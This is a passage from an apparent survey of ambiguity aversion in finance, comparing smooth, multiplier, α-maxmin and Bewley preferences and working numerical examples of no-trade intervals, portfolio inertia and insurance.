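The smooth model is popular in finance because it is tractable. For example, Borgonovo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* to derive trading rules for fund managers with option-like pay, and find that ambiguity aversion lowers the managers' risky exposure.

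The foundations of the smooth ambiguity model are more controversial. Epstein and Schneider repeat a thought experiment in which a bettor knows nothing about the mix of colours in one urn and a little about the mix in another, though what she knows favours neither colour. They argue that the model often implies she would pay more to bet on the urn she knows less about. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (2012) that their theory handles such cases without difficulty. Denti and Pomatto (2022) have since derived the model from axioms on the kind of acts that Gilboa and Schmeidler used. They concentrate on a decision-maker who believes data could reveal the true probabilities.

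### Multiplier preferences

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences, inspired by robust control theory in engineering, also involve a worst case, yet they produce no interval. The investor has a best guess P* and worries that it is wrong. She considers every distribution P, but adds a penalty that grows with its distance from P*:

V(f) = min over all P of {E_P[u(f)] + κR(P‖P*)}

R is the relative entropy, E_P[log(P/P*)], which is zero only when P equals P*. A smaller κ means greater concern about error.

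Taking the minimum does not create a kink at θ = 0, because P* is the only worst case there. When the investor holds no position, every distribution gives the same expected utility, and all except P* carry a penalty. As her position grows, the worst case moves gradually away from P*. A maxmin investor's worst prior instead jumps at θ = 0, because all the priors in her set give the same expected utility there.

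Suppose the asset pays 1 or 3, with even odds as the best guess, utility is linear and κ = 1. At a price of 1.9, the investor buys about 0.1 units. At that point, the high payoff has a probability of 0.45 in her worst case, so the expected payoff equals the price and she stops buying. With κ = 0.1, she buys about 0.01 units at the same price. In both cases, she switches from buying to selling at a price of 2.

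If she used relative entropy as a limit instead of a penalty, she would again have a no-trade interval. For example, if she considered only distributions whose relative entropy from even odds is at most 0.02, the probability of the high payoff would range from about 0.4 to 0.6, and she would not trade at prices between about 1.8 and 2.2. More generally, when an investor evaluates positions by a penalized worst case, her no-trade interval runs from the lowest to the highest expected payoff among the distributions that carry no penalty.

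Epstein and Schneider show that multiplier preferences can also be written as

V(f) = −κ log E_P*[exp(−u(f)/κ)]

For assets that pay a definite amount in each state, the investor therefore chooses exactly like an expected-utility maximizer with prior P* and the more concave utility function −exp(−u/κ). This implies Arrow's single switch price. She can still prefer a lottery with stated odds to a bet on an unknown urn. But if one ambiguous urn holds at least 40 balls of each colour and another could hold any mixture, she cannot prefer the first urn both when betting on one colour and when betting on the other.

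### Mixing the worst and best cases

Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that a decision-maker might weigh the worst case against the best. The modern version, α-maxmin, gives weight α to the lowest expected utility and the rest to the highest:

V(θ) = α min E_P[u(W + θ(X − p))] + (1 − α) max E_P[u(W + θ(X − p))]

Let l and h be the lower and upper expectations of the payoff. For positions just above zero, the slope of the objective is u′(W)[αl + (1 − α)h − p]. Just below zero, the worst and best priors are reversed, so the slope is u′(W)[αh + (1 − α)l − p]. The slope below zero minus the slope above is u′(W)(2α − 1)(h − l), so a no-trade interval exists only if α exceeds one half.

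The maxmin investor whose interval runs from 1.8 to 2.4 has α = 1. If α falls to 0.75, she buys below 0.75 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 2.4 = 1.95 and shorts above 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 1.8 = 2.25. At α = 0.5 both prices are 2.1 and the interval vanishes. At α = 0.25 she is willing to buy below 2.25 and to short above 1.95, so at 2.1 she prefers either trade to holding nothing. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (Anthropelos and Schneider, 2022) shows that such an ambiguity seeker never chooses a zero position.

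An observer cannot infer α from a no-trade interval of 1.95 to 2.25. A pure maxmin investor who put the probability of the high payoff between 0.475 and 0.625 would value every position in this asset the same way as the investor with α = 0.75 and a range of 0.4 to 0.7. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, note the same problem in a portfolio experiment, where α-maxmin and a single prior each fit a little over 40 per cent of the subjects better than the other. The prices at which an investor starts to trade therefore identify her lower and upper expectations only if she considers the worst case alone.

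Anthropelos and Schneider also derive a simple formula for an investor whose priors lie within a certain distance of a reference distribution. She values a position at its expected utility under the reference distribution minus δ times the standard deviation of that utility. For positions θ near zero, the standard deviation is proportional to |θ|, which has a kink at zero, so the interval is the expected payoff plus or minus δσ. Epstein and Zin's premium for known odds, kσ, has the same form. For the asset that pays 1 or 3, with even odds as the reference, δ = 0.2 gives the same interval as the fair coin, from 1.8 to 2.2, so one could not tell from her trades in that asset alone which kind of caution she has.

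### A test with two assets

Mukerji and Tallon proposed comparing two assets that have the same two payoffs but depend on different events. One depends on a balanced spinner whose sectors the person can see, and the other on a real event, such as whether a share finishes the year above some price. If the person's no-trade interval for the share asset strictly contains her interval for the spinner asset, she regards some of the events as ambiguous. The same conclusion follows if she has a single switch price for the spinner asset and that price lies inside her interval for the share asset.

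First-order risk aversion alone cannot produce nested intervals. A rank-dependent investor's buying and selling prices under a single prior both rise as the high payoff becomes more likely, so changing the odds never puts one interval strictly inside another.

Suppose someone's no-trade interval is 1.8 to 2.2 for the spinner asset and 1.6 to 2.4 for the share asset. At 1.7 she buys only the spinner asset, and at 2.3 she shorts only the spinner asset. Mukerji and Tallon assume that adding the same sure amount to two small positions does not change which one she prefers. Both comparisons therefore carry over to a common price, such as 2, where she would rather buy the spinner asset than the share asset and would also rather short it. Nested intervals always imply this pattern at some stakes (their Proposition 2). It is Ellsberg's pattern, with the spinner as the urn with known contents.

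Proposition 3 connects the pattern to a definition of ambiguity by Larry Epstein and Jiankang Zhang. In their definition, an event is unambiguous if changing the payoff on it never changes which of two other events the person treats as more likely, and the same holds for its complement. The two purchases pay differently only when exactly one asset turns out high. Her preference for the spinner purchase suggests that she treats "spinner high, share low" as more likely than "spinner low, share high". Her preference for the spinner short sale suggests the opposite. The two comparisons otherwise differ only in what she receives when both assets are high or both are low, so at least one of those two events must be ambiguous. If the spinner's outcomes are unambiguous, the share's outcomes are ambiguous, and her choices rule out a liking for ambiguity.

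The experimenter need not know how much the person values the prize, which in Mukerji and Tallon's example is a banana. If the person is known to behave like an expected-utility maximizer when betting on spinners, a no-trade interval for a bet on any event shows that she finds the event ambiguous. The test requires offers at many prices, including the chance to go short. It also doesn't detect smooth ambiguity aversion, which gives a single switch price for both assets.

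### Does Ellsberg's pattern imply an interval?

Mukerji and Tallon stated in their Proposition 1 that Ellsberg's preferences lead to inertia. The result applies to a person who prefers bets on the known Urn II to bets on the unknown Urn I at any stakes, is indifferent between the colours in Urn II and does not enjoy risk. Suppose she can buy or short an asset that pays w if a ball from Urn I is red and z if it is black, at a price halfway between w and z. Buying it is a bet on one colour with equal possible gains and losses, and shorting it is the same bet on the other colour. She likes each less than the corresponding bet on Urn II, which has an expected profit of zero and is therefore no better for her than not betting. So she takes no position at the halfway price. They then argued that, because her preferences are continuous, she must also take no position at nearby prices.

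*A Comment on “Ellsberg’s two-color experiment, portfolio inertia and ambiguity”* (Higashi, Mukerji and colleagues, 2008) identifies the error in that last step. Continuity gives a range of nearby prices for each size of bet, but that range can shrink to nothing as the size of the bet approaches zero. The paper's counterexample is a smooth investor with φ(x) = −e^(−x), who satisfies every assumption of the proposition but has no interval.

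With Greinecker and Kuzmics's asset and a = 1, the smooth investor will accept a small enough position at every price except zero. She refuses to buy or short a whole unit at prices within about 0.12 of zero, but that distance falls to about 0.0125 for a tenth of a unit and 0.00125 for a hundredth.

Higashi and colleagues repaired the proposition with three more axioms. Monotonicity, also one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, means that higher payoffs in every state are never worse. Local convexity requires that if a bet is at least as good as nothing, so are all sufficiently small fractions of it. So if she refuses all small positions, she also refuses large ones. Persistence, the decisive axiom, requires that for some bet on Urn II and some sure bonus, she prefers the bet to the corresponding bet on Urn I plus the bonus, and still does when all the payoffs shrink in proportion, however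 small they become. With these axioms she has a no-trade interval, though it need not be centred on the halfway price.

A risk-neutral maxmin investor who puts the probability of red in Urn I between 0.3 and 0.7 satisfies persistence. A bet that wins or loses 100 has a worst-case expected value of −40 on Urn I and 0 on Urn II. Adding a bonus of 10 to the Urn I bet raises its value to −30, which is still below 0, and dividing all the payoffs by a thousand does not change the ranking.

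The smooth investor with a = 1 reverses her preference when the bet is scaled down. Suppose she can win or lose 1 on an urn whose probability of red is either 1/4 or 3/4, with a bonus of 0.05. The ambiguity lowers the bet's value to her by 0.12, which is more than the bonus, so she prefers the same bet without a bonus on the known urn. At a tenth of the scale, the bonus is 0.005, but the ambiguity lowers the bet's value by only about 0.00125, so she takes the unknown urn.

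Higashi and colleagues call their counterexample a "knife-edge" case because it works only if the average prior makes red and black exactly equally likely. If that prior favoured red even slightly, then at small enough stakes the smooth investor would rather bet on red from Urn I than from Urn II, which breaks Ellsberg's pattern. But nothing in Ellsberg's description of Urn I favours either colour, and Higashi and colleagues consider the symmetric average prior plausible. An experimenter could therefore separate the two theories by adding a small bonus to bets on the unknown urn and scaling down all the payoffs, but a reversal might appear only at stakes too small for anyone to care about.

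## Refusing to move from certainty and refusing to move from the status quo

The investor in Dow and Werlang's theorem starts with certain wealth and none of the asset. If she does not trade, she both keeps what she has and avoids ambiguity, so her behaviour does not show which she cares about. But when investors already own something uncertain, those with maxmin preferences move towards certainty, whereas those with the preferences Truman Bewley proposed in 1986 tend to keep what they have.

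### Bewley's unanimity rule and inertia assumption

Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to rank every pair of options. His agent has a utility function u and a set of priors C, just as a maxmin agent does. But she prefers f to g if and only if

E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every prior P in C.

If some priors favour f and others favour g, this unanimity rule leaves the two options unranked. With linear utility and P(H) between 0.4 and 0.7, the asset that pays 1 in state L and 3 in state H has an expected payoff between 1.8 and 2.4, so she cannot rank it against any sure amount strictly between 1.8 and 2.4. This is different from indifference. If she were indifferent between the asset and a sure 2.0, she would have to prefer a sure 2.1 to the asset, but she cannot rank those two either.

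The unanimity rule gives her no way to choose between unranked options, and treating them as interchangeable could lose her money. She might swap 2.0 for the asset and then the asset for 1.9, losing 0.1 for certain. Bewley therefore added an inertia assumption, under which the agent accepts an alternative only if she prefers it to the status quo. She then makes neither swap. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, presents the assumption as a guard against inconsistent sequences of this kind.

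Versions of the rule differ over ties. Dana and Riedel (2012), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, let an agent move if the alternative is at least as good under every prior and better under at least one. Their agent would buy the asset at a price of exactly 1.8, but under the strict rule above she would not. For this asset, the versions differ only at the two end prices.

### Starting with one unit

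At a price of 2.0, a maxmin investor who holds none of the asset does not trade, as before. A Bewley investor does not trade either, because neither buying nor shorting has a positive expected profit under every one of her priors. Across her priors, the expected profit from buying a unit ranges from −0.2 to 0.4, and the expected profit from shorting one ranges from −0.4 to 0.2.

If the investor already owns one unit, the two theories predict different choices. A maxmin investor values the unit at 1.8, so she sells it for 2.0. A Bewley investor compares selling with keeping under each prior. Selling gains 0.2 if P(H) is 0.4 but loses 0.4 if P(H) is 0.7, so she keeps the unit.

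In general, let s be the status quo and f an alternative.

- A maxmin agent moves if min E_P[u(f)] − min E_P[u(s)] > 0.
- A Bewley agent moves if min {E_P[u(f)] − E_P[u(s)]} > 0.

The maxmin agent may use a different prior for each option, while the Bewley agent compares both options under the same prior. When s is certain, its expected utility is the same under every prior, so the two conditions coincide and both theories produce Dow and Werlang's interval.

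When s is uncertain, the Bewley agent is more reluctant to move than the maxmin agent. Suppose f has a higher expected utility than s under every prior, and let P be the worst prior for f. The minimum expected utility of f is then higher than the expected utility of s under P, which is at least the minimum for s. A maxmin agent with the same priors therefore accepts every move that the Bewley agent accepts. The converse fails because the maxmin agent accepts the sale at 2.0 and the Bewley agent does not.

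The maxmin owner still shows inertia, but around a holding of zero. At any price between 1.8 and 2.4 she sells exactly one unit, which brings her holding to zero, and then stops. The Bewley owner sells nothing at those prices. Billot and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that Bewley's inertia holds at essentially any initial position.

### Buying an ambiguous asset as a hedge

A second asset, Y, pays 3 in L and 1 in H. Its expected payoff is 3 − 2P(H), which ranges from 1.6 to 2.2. A maxmin investor with no other holdings therefore neither buys nor shorts Y at a price of 2.0.

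Now suppose she owns one unit of the first asset, and write q for P(H). If she buys θ units of Y at a price r, the score of her position is

V(θ) = min over q of [1 + 2q + θ(3 − 2q)] − θr = min over q of [1 + 3θ + 2q(1 − θ)] − θr.

As long as she has bought less than one unit of Y, a higher q is good for her, so the worst value is q = 0.4. Beyond one unit a higher q is bad for her, and the worst value is q = 0.7. Substituting these values gives

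- V(θ) = 1.8 + θ(2.2 − r) for θ up to 1;
- V(θ) = 2.4 + θ(1.6 − r) for θ above 1.

She gains from the first unit at any price below 2.2, but from further units only at prices below 1.6. At a price of 2.0, she buys one unit. The two assets together pay 4 in either state, so the purchase raises her score from 1.8 to 2.0. At prices between 1.6 and 2.2, an investor without holdings buys none of Y, while the owner of the first asset buys one unit.

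Y has the same payoffs for both investors. The owner is willing to pay 2.2 for it because her existing asset makes q = 0.4 her worst prior, and Y's expected payoff is highest under that prior.

Ambiguity aversion can therefore make an investor more willing to buy. A risk-neutral expected-utility investor with P(H) = 0.55 would pay at most 1.9 for Y, whatever else she owned. Risk aversion alone raises this price slightly. If she had logarithmic utility, 10 in cash and one unit of the first asset, she would pay up to about 1.98 per unit for a small amount of Y. A maxmin investor with the same utility and holdings would pay up to about 2.28.

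The Bewley owner declines to buy Y at 2.0 because the purchase changes her expected wealth by anything from −0.4 to 0.2. With linear utility, her existing asset cancels out of the comparison because she holds it whether or not she buys Y. With logarithmic utility and 10 in cash, the asset only shifts her no-trade interval for small amounts of Y to about 1.67–2.28.

| Starting position | Offer | Maxmin investor | Bewley investor |
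|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | Buy the first asset at 2.0 | Declines | Declines |
| Cash only | Buy Y at 2.0 | Declines | Declines |
| One unit of the first asset | Sell it at 2.0 | Sells | Keeps it |
| One unit of the first asset | Buy Y at 2.0 | Buys | Declines |

A Bewley investor accepts a hedge as part of a package. Starting from cash, she would refuse either asset at 1.95, but she would buy the pair for 3.9 because it pays 4 for certain. The Reserve Bank paper makes the general point that a mixture of two gambles can be clearly better than the status quo even if neither gamble is. But if she already owned the first asset, she would refuse to complete the pair by buying Y at 1.95.

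### Endowments that cannot be hedged

The owner in these examples could return to certainty by selling her asset or by buying Y. Other endowments, such as uncertain future wages, may be impossible to sell or to offset with the available assets. Anthropelos and Schneider show that, in their model, if the payoff of such an endowment is linearly independent of the asset's, the no-trade interval shrinks to a single price and portfolio inertia disappears.

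When a maxmin investor's penalty for ambiguity is δ times the standard deviation of her utility, the penalty has a kink only where it is zero, which requires her wealth to be certain. If her endowment carries a risk she cannot hedge, no position in the asset makes her wealth certain, so she never reaches the kink.

In the earlier example, with even odds under the reference distribution and δ = 0.2, her no-trade interval ran from 1.8 to 2.2. Suppose that her utility is linear, and give her one unit of an asset Z that she cannot sell. It also pays 1 or 3 with even odds under the reference distribution, and it is uncorrelated with the first asset. Apart from a constant, the value of buying θ units at a price p is

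θ(2 − p) − 0.2√(1 + θ²).

This function is smooth at θ = 0, and she switches from buying to shorting at a price of 2. At 1.9 she buys about 0.58 units, although without Z she would have bought none. A small purchase hardly adds to the ambiguity she already bears.

An endowment removes the no-trade interval if it makes one prior the worst before the investor trades, but linear independence does not guarantee this for every set of priors. Anthropelos and Schneider's investor considers all distributions sufficiently close to the reference distribution, so the odds of Z are ambiguous as well. If she instead knew Z to be a fair coin toss independent of the first asset, Z would add the same amount to her expected wealth under every prior, and she would again not trade at prices between 1.8 and 2.2.

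### Who buys insurance

Dana and Riedel studied how these attitudes affect an insurance market. Their economy has two people whose endowments are exact opposites, so together they can eliminate all uncertainty. Each endowment has a part R, whose odds are known, and a part U, whose odds are ambiguous. In every period, R changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance 1. The change in U is also normal with variance 1, but its mean could be anything from −κ to κ. Both people have exponential utility with risk aversion 1.

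If they are maxmin agents, they insure both parts fully in every equilibrium. If they are Bewley agents, they always insure R, since all the priors agree about it, but what they do about U depends on κ:

- When κ is at most 1, full insurance is an equilibrium that satisfies the inertia assumption.
- When κ exceeds 1, full insurance is no longer such an equilibrium.
- When κ is at least 1, there is an equilibrium in which both people keep all of U.

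A one-period calculation shows where the threshold comes from. With this utility function, a normally distributed payoff is worth its mean minus half its variance. Under the prior most favourable to the first person's endowment, R + U has mean κ and variance 2, so it is worth κ − 1, while full insurance is worth 0. If κ exceeds 1, the endowment is worth more than full insurance under at least one prior, which is enough to stop a Bewley agent from insuring. A maxmin agent values the same endowment at −κ − 1, so more ambiguity makes her more eager to insure.

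The order of the offers can also matter to a Bewley agent. Suppose κ = 0.8. Under the most favourable prior her endowment is worth −0.2, so she accepts an offer to insure both parts at once. But if she insures R first, she then refuses to insure U, her new status quo, because it is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 under that prior.

Bewley anticipated the contrast when he remarked that people with Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences "would be very apt to buy insurance", whereas uncertainty aversion in his own sense could discourage it (quoted in Billot and colleagues). Dana and Riedel's model has infinitely many equilibria with inertia, so it does not predict exactly how much insurance Bewley agents buy. When κ is below 1, people retain a little of U in some of these equilibria.

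### What fixes the status quo

A Bewley agent choosing between the first asset and 2.0 in cash keeps whichever she starts with. A maxmin agent takes the cash in both cases. Predicting a Bewley agent's choice therefore requires knowing her status quo as well as her options, and anyone who can set the status quo can influence the outcome.

Bewley's theory takes the status quo as given, but in practice it may be unclear. An employee who receives a new pension form could regard either her present contribution or the form's default as the status quo. By the definition used here, the status quo is whatever she gets if she does nothing, which may change when her employer changes the default.

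A default can also convey information. In *On Deciding When to Decide*, Gilboa and Wang (2017) consider an employee who knows little about pensions and supposes that a benevolent administration has made the most common choice the default. She might do well to accept it, but if every employee reasons this way, they could all settle on a poor choice. In *Rational status quo* (Wang and Gilboa, 2019), a decision-maker uses past cases to compare theories, one of which is that her current choice is best. She keeps that choice as long as this theory ranks above all the others. This kind of inertia requires only that she has learned something from the past, so it is not by itself evidence of Bewley preferences.

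Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, propose a rule under which an ambiguous status quo increases inertia. In its simplest version, an agent gives up the status quo only if the alternative's lowest expected utility exceeds the status quo's highest. When the status quo is certain, this agrees with Bewley's rule. But suppose she owns the first asset and is offered an identical one plus a sure 0.1 in exchange. A Bewley agent accepts, because she gains 0.1 under every prior. Under the stricter rule, she refuses because the new asset's lowest expected utility, 1.9, is below the current asset's highest, 2.4. She would accept only if the bonus exceeded 0.6. Echenique and colleagues intend the rule for people who know the range of results an option can have but cannot compare two options state by state.

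### Is Bewley's inertia assumed or derived?

Dow and Werlang derived their interval from a rule for ranking positions that does not depend on a status quo. Billot and colleagues observe that Bewley instead builds inertia into his model to determine the choice when the priors rank options differently. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) likewise treats the default option and the inertia condition as assumptions added to an incomplete ranking.

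The unanimity rule does not imply inertia. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) describes another rule based on a set of priors, "justifiable preferences", under which f is at least as good as g if at least one prior says so. At a price of 2.0, an agent with these preferences is indifferent between buying the first asset and staying out, so she has no reason to prefer staying out. Her ranking is complete but not transitive. She is indifferent between the asset and 2.0, and between the asset and 2.1, yet she prefers 2.1 to 2.0.

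Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, answered the objection by reversing the order of the argument. He started with an agent's preferences under each possible status quo and with none. One of his axioms is that if she likes one option at least as much as another when the first is not the status quo, she strictly prefers the first when it is. Together with versions of monotonicity, continuity and independence, and an axiom limiting when the status quo can affect her choices, this implies that she has a set of priors and leaves the status quo only if the change is better under every prior.

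Ortoleva's theorem derives the priors and the unanimity rule from testable behaviour. It fits an experiment he cites, in which people given an ambiguous option tended to keep it. But it does not explain why anyone should favour the status quo, because a bias towards it is one of the axioms.

The theorem does fill another gap in Bewley's theory. Suppose an investor with only cash can buy either the first asset at 1.7 or Y at 1.5, but not both. Each purchase has an expected profit between 0.1 and 0.7, so each beats the status quo under every prior. But which purchase is better depends on the prior, and, as the Reserve Bank paper points out, the inertia assumption does not determine the choice when several alternatives beat the status quo. Ortoleva's agent chooses between them as she would if she had no status quo. In one version of his model, she makes this choice using a single prior. If that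 prior gave P(H) = 0.5, the expected profit would be 0.3 on the first asset and 0.5 on Y, so she would buy Y.

The maxmin rule can be seen as resting on a default of its own. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) consider an agent who can defend a preference to others only when all her priors support it, but must decide anyway. They assume that her decisions follow a complete, transitive and continuous ranking and respect every unanimous preference. They also assume "Default to Certainty", under which she strictly prefers a sure option unless every prior rates the uncertain one at least as highly. They prove that she must then be a maxmin agent with the same set of priors.

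The first asset shows why. It is worth at least as much as a sure 1.8 under every prior, but for any larger sure amount, such as 1.81, it is worth less under some priors. She takes the larger sure amount by default, so the asset must be worth exactly 1.8 to her. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that such strong caution is a demanding assumption. Without it, she could respect every unanimous preference and still follow the maxmin rule with a smaller set of priors, or maximize expected utility with just one.

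## Many assets, continuous trading and markets

In Dow and Werlang's model, an investor makes one decision about one asset. Their result carries over to an investor who can trade at every moment, because she faces a small version of the same problem each time. With many assets, or with other investors in the market, the outcome depends more on exactly what is ambiguous.

### Trading at every moment

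In Robert Merton's 1969 model, a stock's price moves randomly with an expected growth rate μ, called the drift, and a volatility σ, while a safe asset grows at the rate r. An expected-utility investor with constant relative risk aversion a keeps the share (μ − r)/(aσ²) of her wealth in the stock. Lin and Riedel (2014), in *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity*, replaced the known drift and volatility with ranges. The solution has the same three cases as Kozhan's one-period formula. If the lowest possible drift is above r, the maxmin investor buys the stock and uses that drift in Merton's formula. If the highest possible drift is below r, she shorts the stock and uses that drift instead. In both cases she uses the highest possible σ. If r lies between the lowest and highest drifts, she holds none of the stock.

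Suppose the stock's expected excess return, μ − r, is 4 per cent a year, but the investor knows it only to within κ. Volatility σ is 20 per cent and her risk aversion a is 2, so aσ² is 8 per cent. With κ = 0 she puts 4/8 of her wealth, or 50 per cent, into the stock. With κ = 1 per cent, her worst case is an excess return of 3 per cent, and she puts in 37.5 per cent of her wealth. At κ = 4 per cent she holds no stock, and the same is true for any larger κ. The drift in this model may move within its range at any time, so past returns never narrow the range.

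Ambiguity about volatility creates no such threshold. If the excess return were known to be 4 per cent but volatility could be anything from 20 to 25 per cent, she would invest 32 per cent. The worst case is the highest volatility whether she buys or sells short, so there is no kink at zero.

Lin and Riedel also consider an ambiguous interest rate. A saver fears a low rate and a borrower fears a high one, so the worst prior changes, and creates a kink, where the investor neither saves nor borrows and has exactly 100 per cent of her wealth in the stock. If the interest rate lies between 1 and 3 per cent, and volatility and risk aversion are as before, she keeps all her wealth in the stock at any known drift from 9 to 11 per cent. Ambiguity makes her keep a risky position here because it is the only one the interest rate cannot affect.

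### Who holds only the safe asset

When r lies inside the range of possible drifts, Lin and Riedel's investor behaves like an expected-utility maximizer who believes the drift equals r. In *Who would invest only in the risk-free asset?*, Azevedo, Pinheiro and colleagues (2016) proved a general version of this for any number of assets and a very wide class of price movements. They measure wealth in units of the safe asset, which removes the interest rate, and show that a maxmin investor holds only the safe asset if and only if one of her priors makes every admissible wealth process a supermartingale.

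A wealth process is the path of an investor's wealth under a trading strategy. It is admissible if her wealth never falls below zero, and it is a supermartingale if her expected future wealth never exceeds her current wealth. So at least one prior must give every strategy an expected profit of zero or less.

One half of the proof is short. Let Q be such a prior, x her initial wealth and X_T her final wealth under any strategy. Then

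min E_P[u(X_T)] ≤ E_Q[u(X_T)] ≤ u(E_Q[X_T]) ≤ u(x).

The first step holds because Q is one of her priors, the second because u is concave, and the third because no strategy has an expected profit under Q. So no strategy is better than keeping x.

For the other half, suppose that keeping x is best. A minimax theorem then gives a single prior under which keeping x would also be best for an investor who held only that prior. Such an investor stays out of the market only if no strategy offers an expected profit under that prior. This half also assumes that the set of priors is convex and compact, that no prior allows arbitrage, and that the utility function satisfies some standard smoothness and growth conditions.

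If the assets trade only once, the investor stays out exactly when some prior makes every asset's expected payoff equal to its price. With one asset, this condition gives Dow and Werlang's no-trade interval. With several assets, the same prior must match all the prices, which can be much harder.

For example, suppose shares in two competing firms each pay 3 if the firm does well and 1 if it does not. The first firm does well with probability q and the second with probability 1.1 − q, where q could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Each share alone has a no-trade interval from 1.8 to 2.4. But the expected payoff of the pair is 4.2 under every prior, so at a price of 2.0 each the investor buys some of both, although she would buy neither if it were the only share available. If the second share costs 2.0, she takes no position in either only when the first costs exactly 2.2. Each share would keep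 its full interval if she thought the two probabilities could vary separately.

### Unknown correlations

*Portfolio Concentration, Portfolio Inertia, and Ambiguous Correlation*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, models an investor who knows the expected return and standard deviation of every asset but not how the returns are correlated. She judges a portfolio by its mean and variance under the least favourable correlations she considers possible.

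The results depend on each asset's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected excess return divided by its standard deviation. Suppose two assets have Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.3, and the investor already holds the best amount of the first. If she knew the correlation ρ between their returns, buying a little of the second would help her when 0.3 − 0.5ρ is positive, which means ρ is below 0.6. Above 0.6, she would gain by shorting the second asset as a hedge.

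Now suppose ρ could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Buying the second asset is worst for her at ρ = 0.7, where the two assets tend to fall together, and shorting it is worst at ρ = 0.4, where the short position is a poor hedge. Either trade would lower her worst-case value, so she holds only the first asset, even though the second is attractive by itself and she knows its odds exactly. She would hold the same portfolio if the second asset's Sharpe ratio were anywhere between 0.2 and 0.35.

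With more assets, the investor leaves one out if it adds nothing to those she holds under some feasible set of correlations. Under those correlations, its expected excess return equals what a regression on their returns would predict. She therefore tends to hold a few assets that have low correlations with each other or very different Sharpe ratios.

But ambiguous correlation does not always lead an investor to hold fewer assets. Suppose three assets have Sharpe ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and every pair has the same unknown correlation, which might be 0.5. The investor buys equal amounts of risk in the first two and shorts half as much of the third. The effects of the correlation on the three pairs cancel out, so the variance of her portfolio does not depend on it. She shorts the third asset, even though its expected excess return is positive, because doing so removes the ambiguity.

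Jiang and colleagues show that this inertia disappears in the smooth model. A smooth investor adjusts her holdings whenever a Sharpe ratio changes.

### Staying at a position other than zero

News of uncertain reliability can also create a kink away from zero. In *Ambiguous Information, Portfolio Inertia, and Excess Volatility*, Illeditsch (2011) found that investors who want to hedge this ambiguity may not react to price changes after surprising news.

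A small example shows how. A share's payoff is normally distributed with mean 10 and variance 1, and an analyst then forecasts 9.5. The investor does not know how good the analyst is, so the weight w that she should give the forecast could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Her revised mean is 10 − 0.5w, and her revised variance is 1 − w. With exponential utility and risk aversion of 1, holding θ shares at a price p is worth

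θ(10 − 0.5w − p) − ½θ²(1 − w).

The terms containing w add up to ½θ(θ − 1)w, which is zero at θ = 1. If she holds less than one share, she fears that the forecast is reliable, because a reliable forecast lowers the mean, but if she holds more, she fears that it is unreliable, because that leaves her with a lot of risk. This change in her worst case creates a kink at one share, so she holds exactly one share at all prices from 9.1 to 9.3. She also has the usual kink at zero, so she holds nothing at prices from 9.7 to 9.9.

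In *Information Inertia*, Illeditsch, Ganguli and Condie describe a holding that does not react to news. This inertia can occur without a kink. Their investor sees a signal s with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She knows that its correlation ρ with the payoff is positive, but not how large. If the asset's Sharpe ratio was 1 before the news, an expected-utility investor who knew ρ would hold (1 + ρs)/(1 − ρ²) times what she would hold without the signal. The table gives the maxmin investor's choices when ρ lies between 0.4 and 0.8.

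| Signal | Worst correlation | Holding, relative to no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.19 |
| −0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| −0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| −2.0 | 0.8 if long, 0.4 if short | 0 |

For signals between −0.8 and −0.4, the worst correlation is ρ = −s. The numerator and the denominator are then both 1 − s², so the holding stays at 1. Worse news lowers the expected payoff, but it also raises the worst correlation, which reduces the remaining risk in the same proportion.

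The investor ignores only news, and still trades when the price changes. The exact cancellation depends on the usual assumptions of normal payoffs and a constant attitude to risk. Under other distributions she reacts a little. Using 84 years of stock returns, Illeditsch and colleagues estimate that such an investor would ignore between 5 and 20 per cent of bad news about the market. If everyone were like her, the stock price would not reflect that news.

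### Investors who stay out of a market

Cao, Wang and Zhang (2005) studied a market in which some investors find a stock more ambiguous than others do. The most uncertain investors may hold none of it, which affects the price the others pay.

Suppose there is one share per investor. The best estimate of its payoff is 10, with a variance of 1, and everyone has risk aversion of 1. At price p, an investor who thinks the estimate could be wrong by κ buys 10 − κ − p shares, if that number is positive. If half the investors have κ = 1 and half have κ = 2, the market clears at a price of 7.5. Each investor with κ = 1 then holds 1.5 shares, and each with κ = 2 holds 0.5.

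Now suppose half the investors have κ = 0 and half have κ = 3, which leaves the average unchanged. The second group's lower expectation is only 7, so its members hold no shares. Each member of the first group must then hold two shares, which they are willing to do at a price of 8. The expected profit per share falls from 2.5 to 2. A market with many frightened investors need not have low prices, because those who abstain don't affect the price unless it moves outside their no-trade interval.

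Whether people stay out also depends on what they can buy. In *Index Investing and Asset Pricing under Information Asymmetry and Ambiguity Aversion*, Huang and Teoh (2017) consider investors with different information who can buy an index fund that weights companies by market value. Even with this fund, ambiguity-averse investors hold undiversified portfolios. If a passive fund's weights also reflect how precise the information about each company is, they all hold what they would have held without ambiguity.

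### Quotes without trade

During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many assets hardly traded although dealers still quoted prices for them. Easley and O'Hara (2010), in *Liquidity and valuation in an uncertain world*, explain this with a model in which traders have Bewley's preferences. The model yields a bid price and an ask price at which nobody trades.

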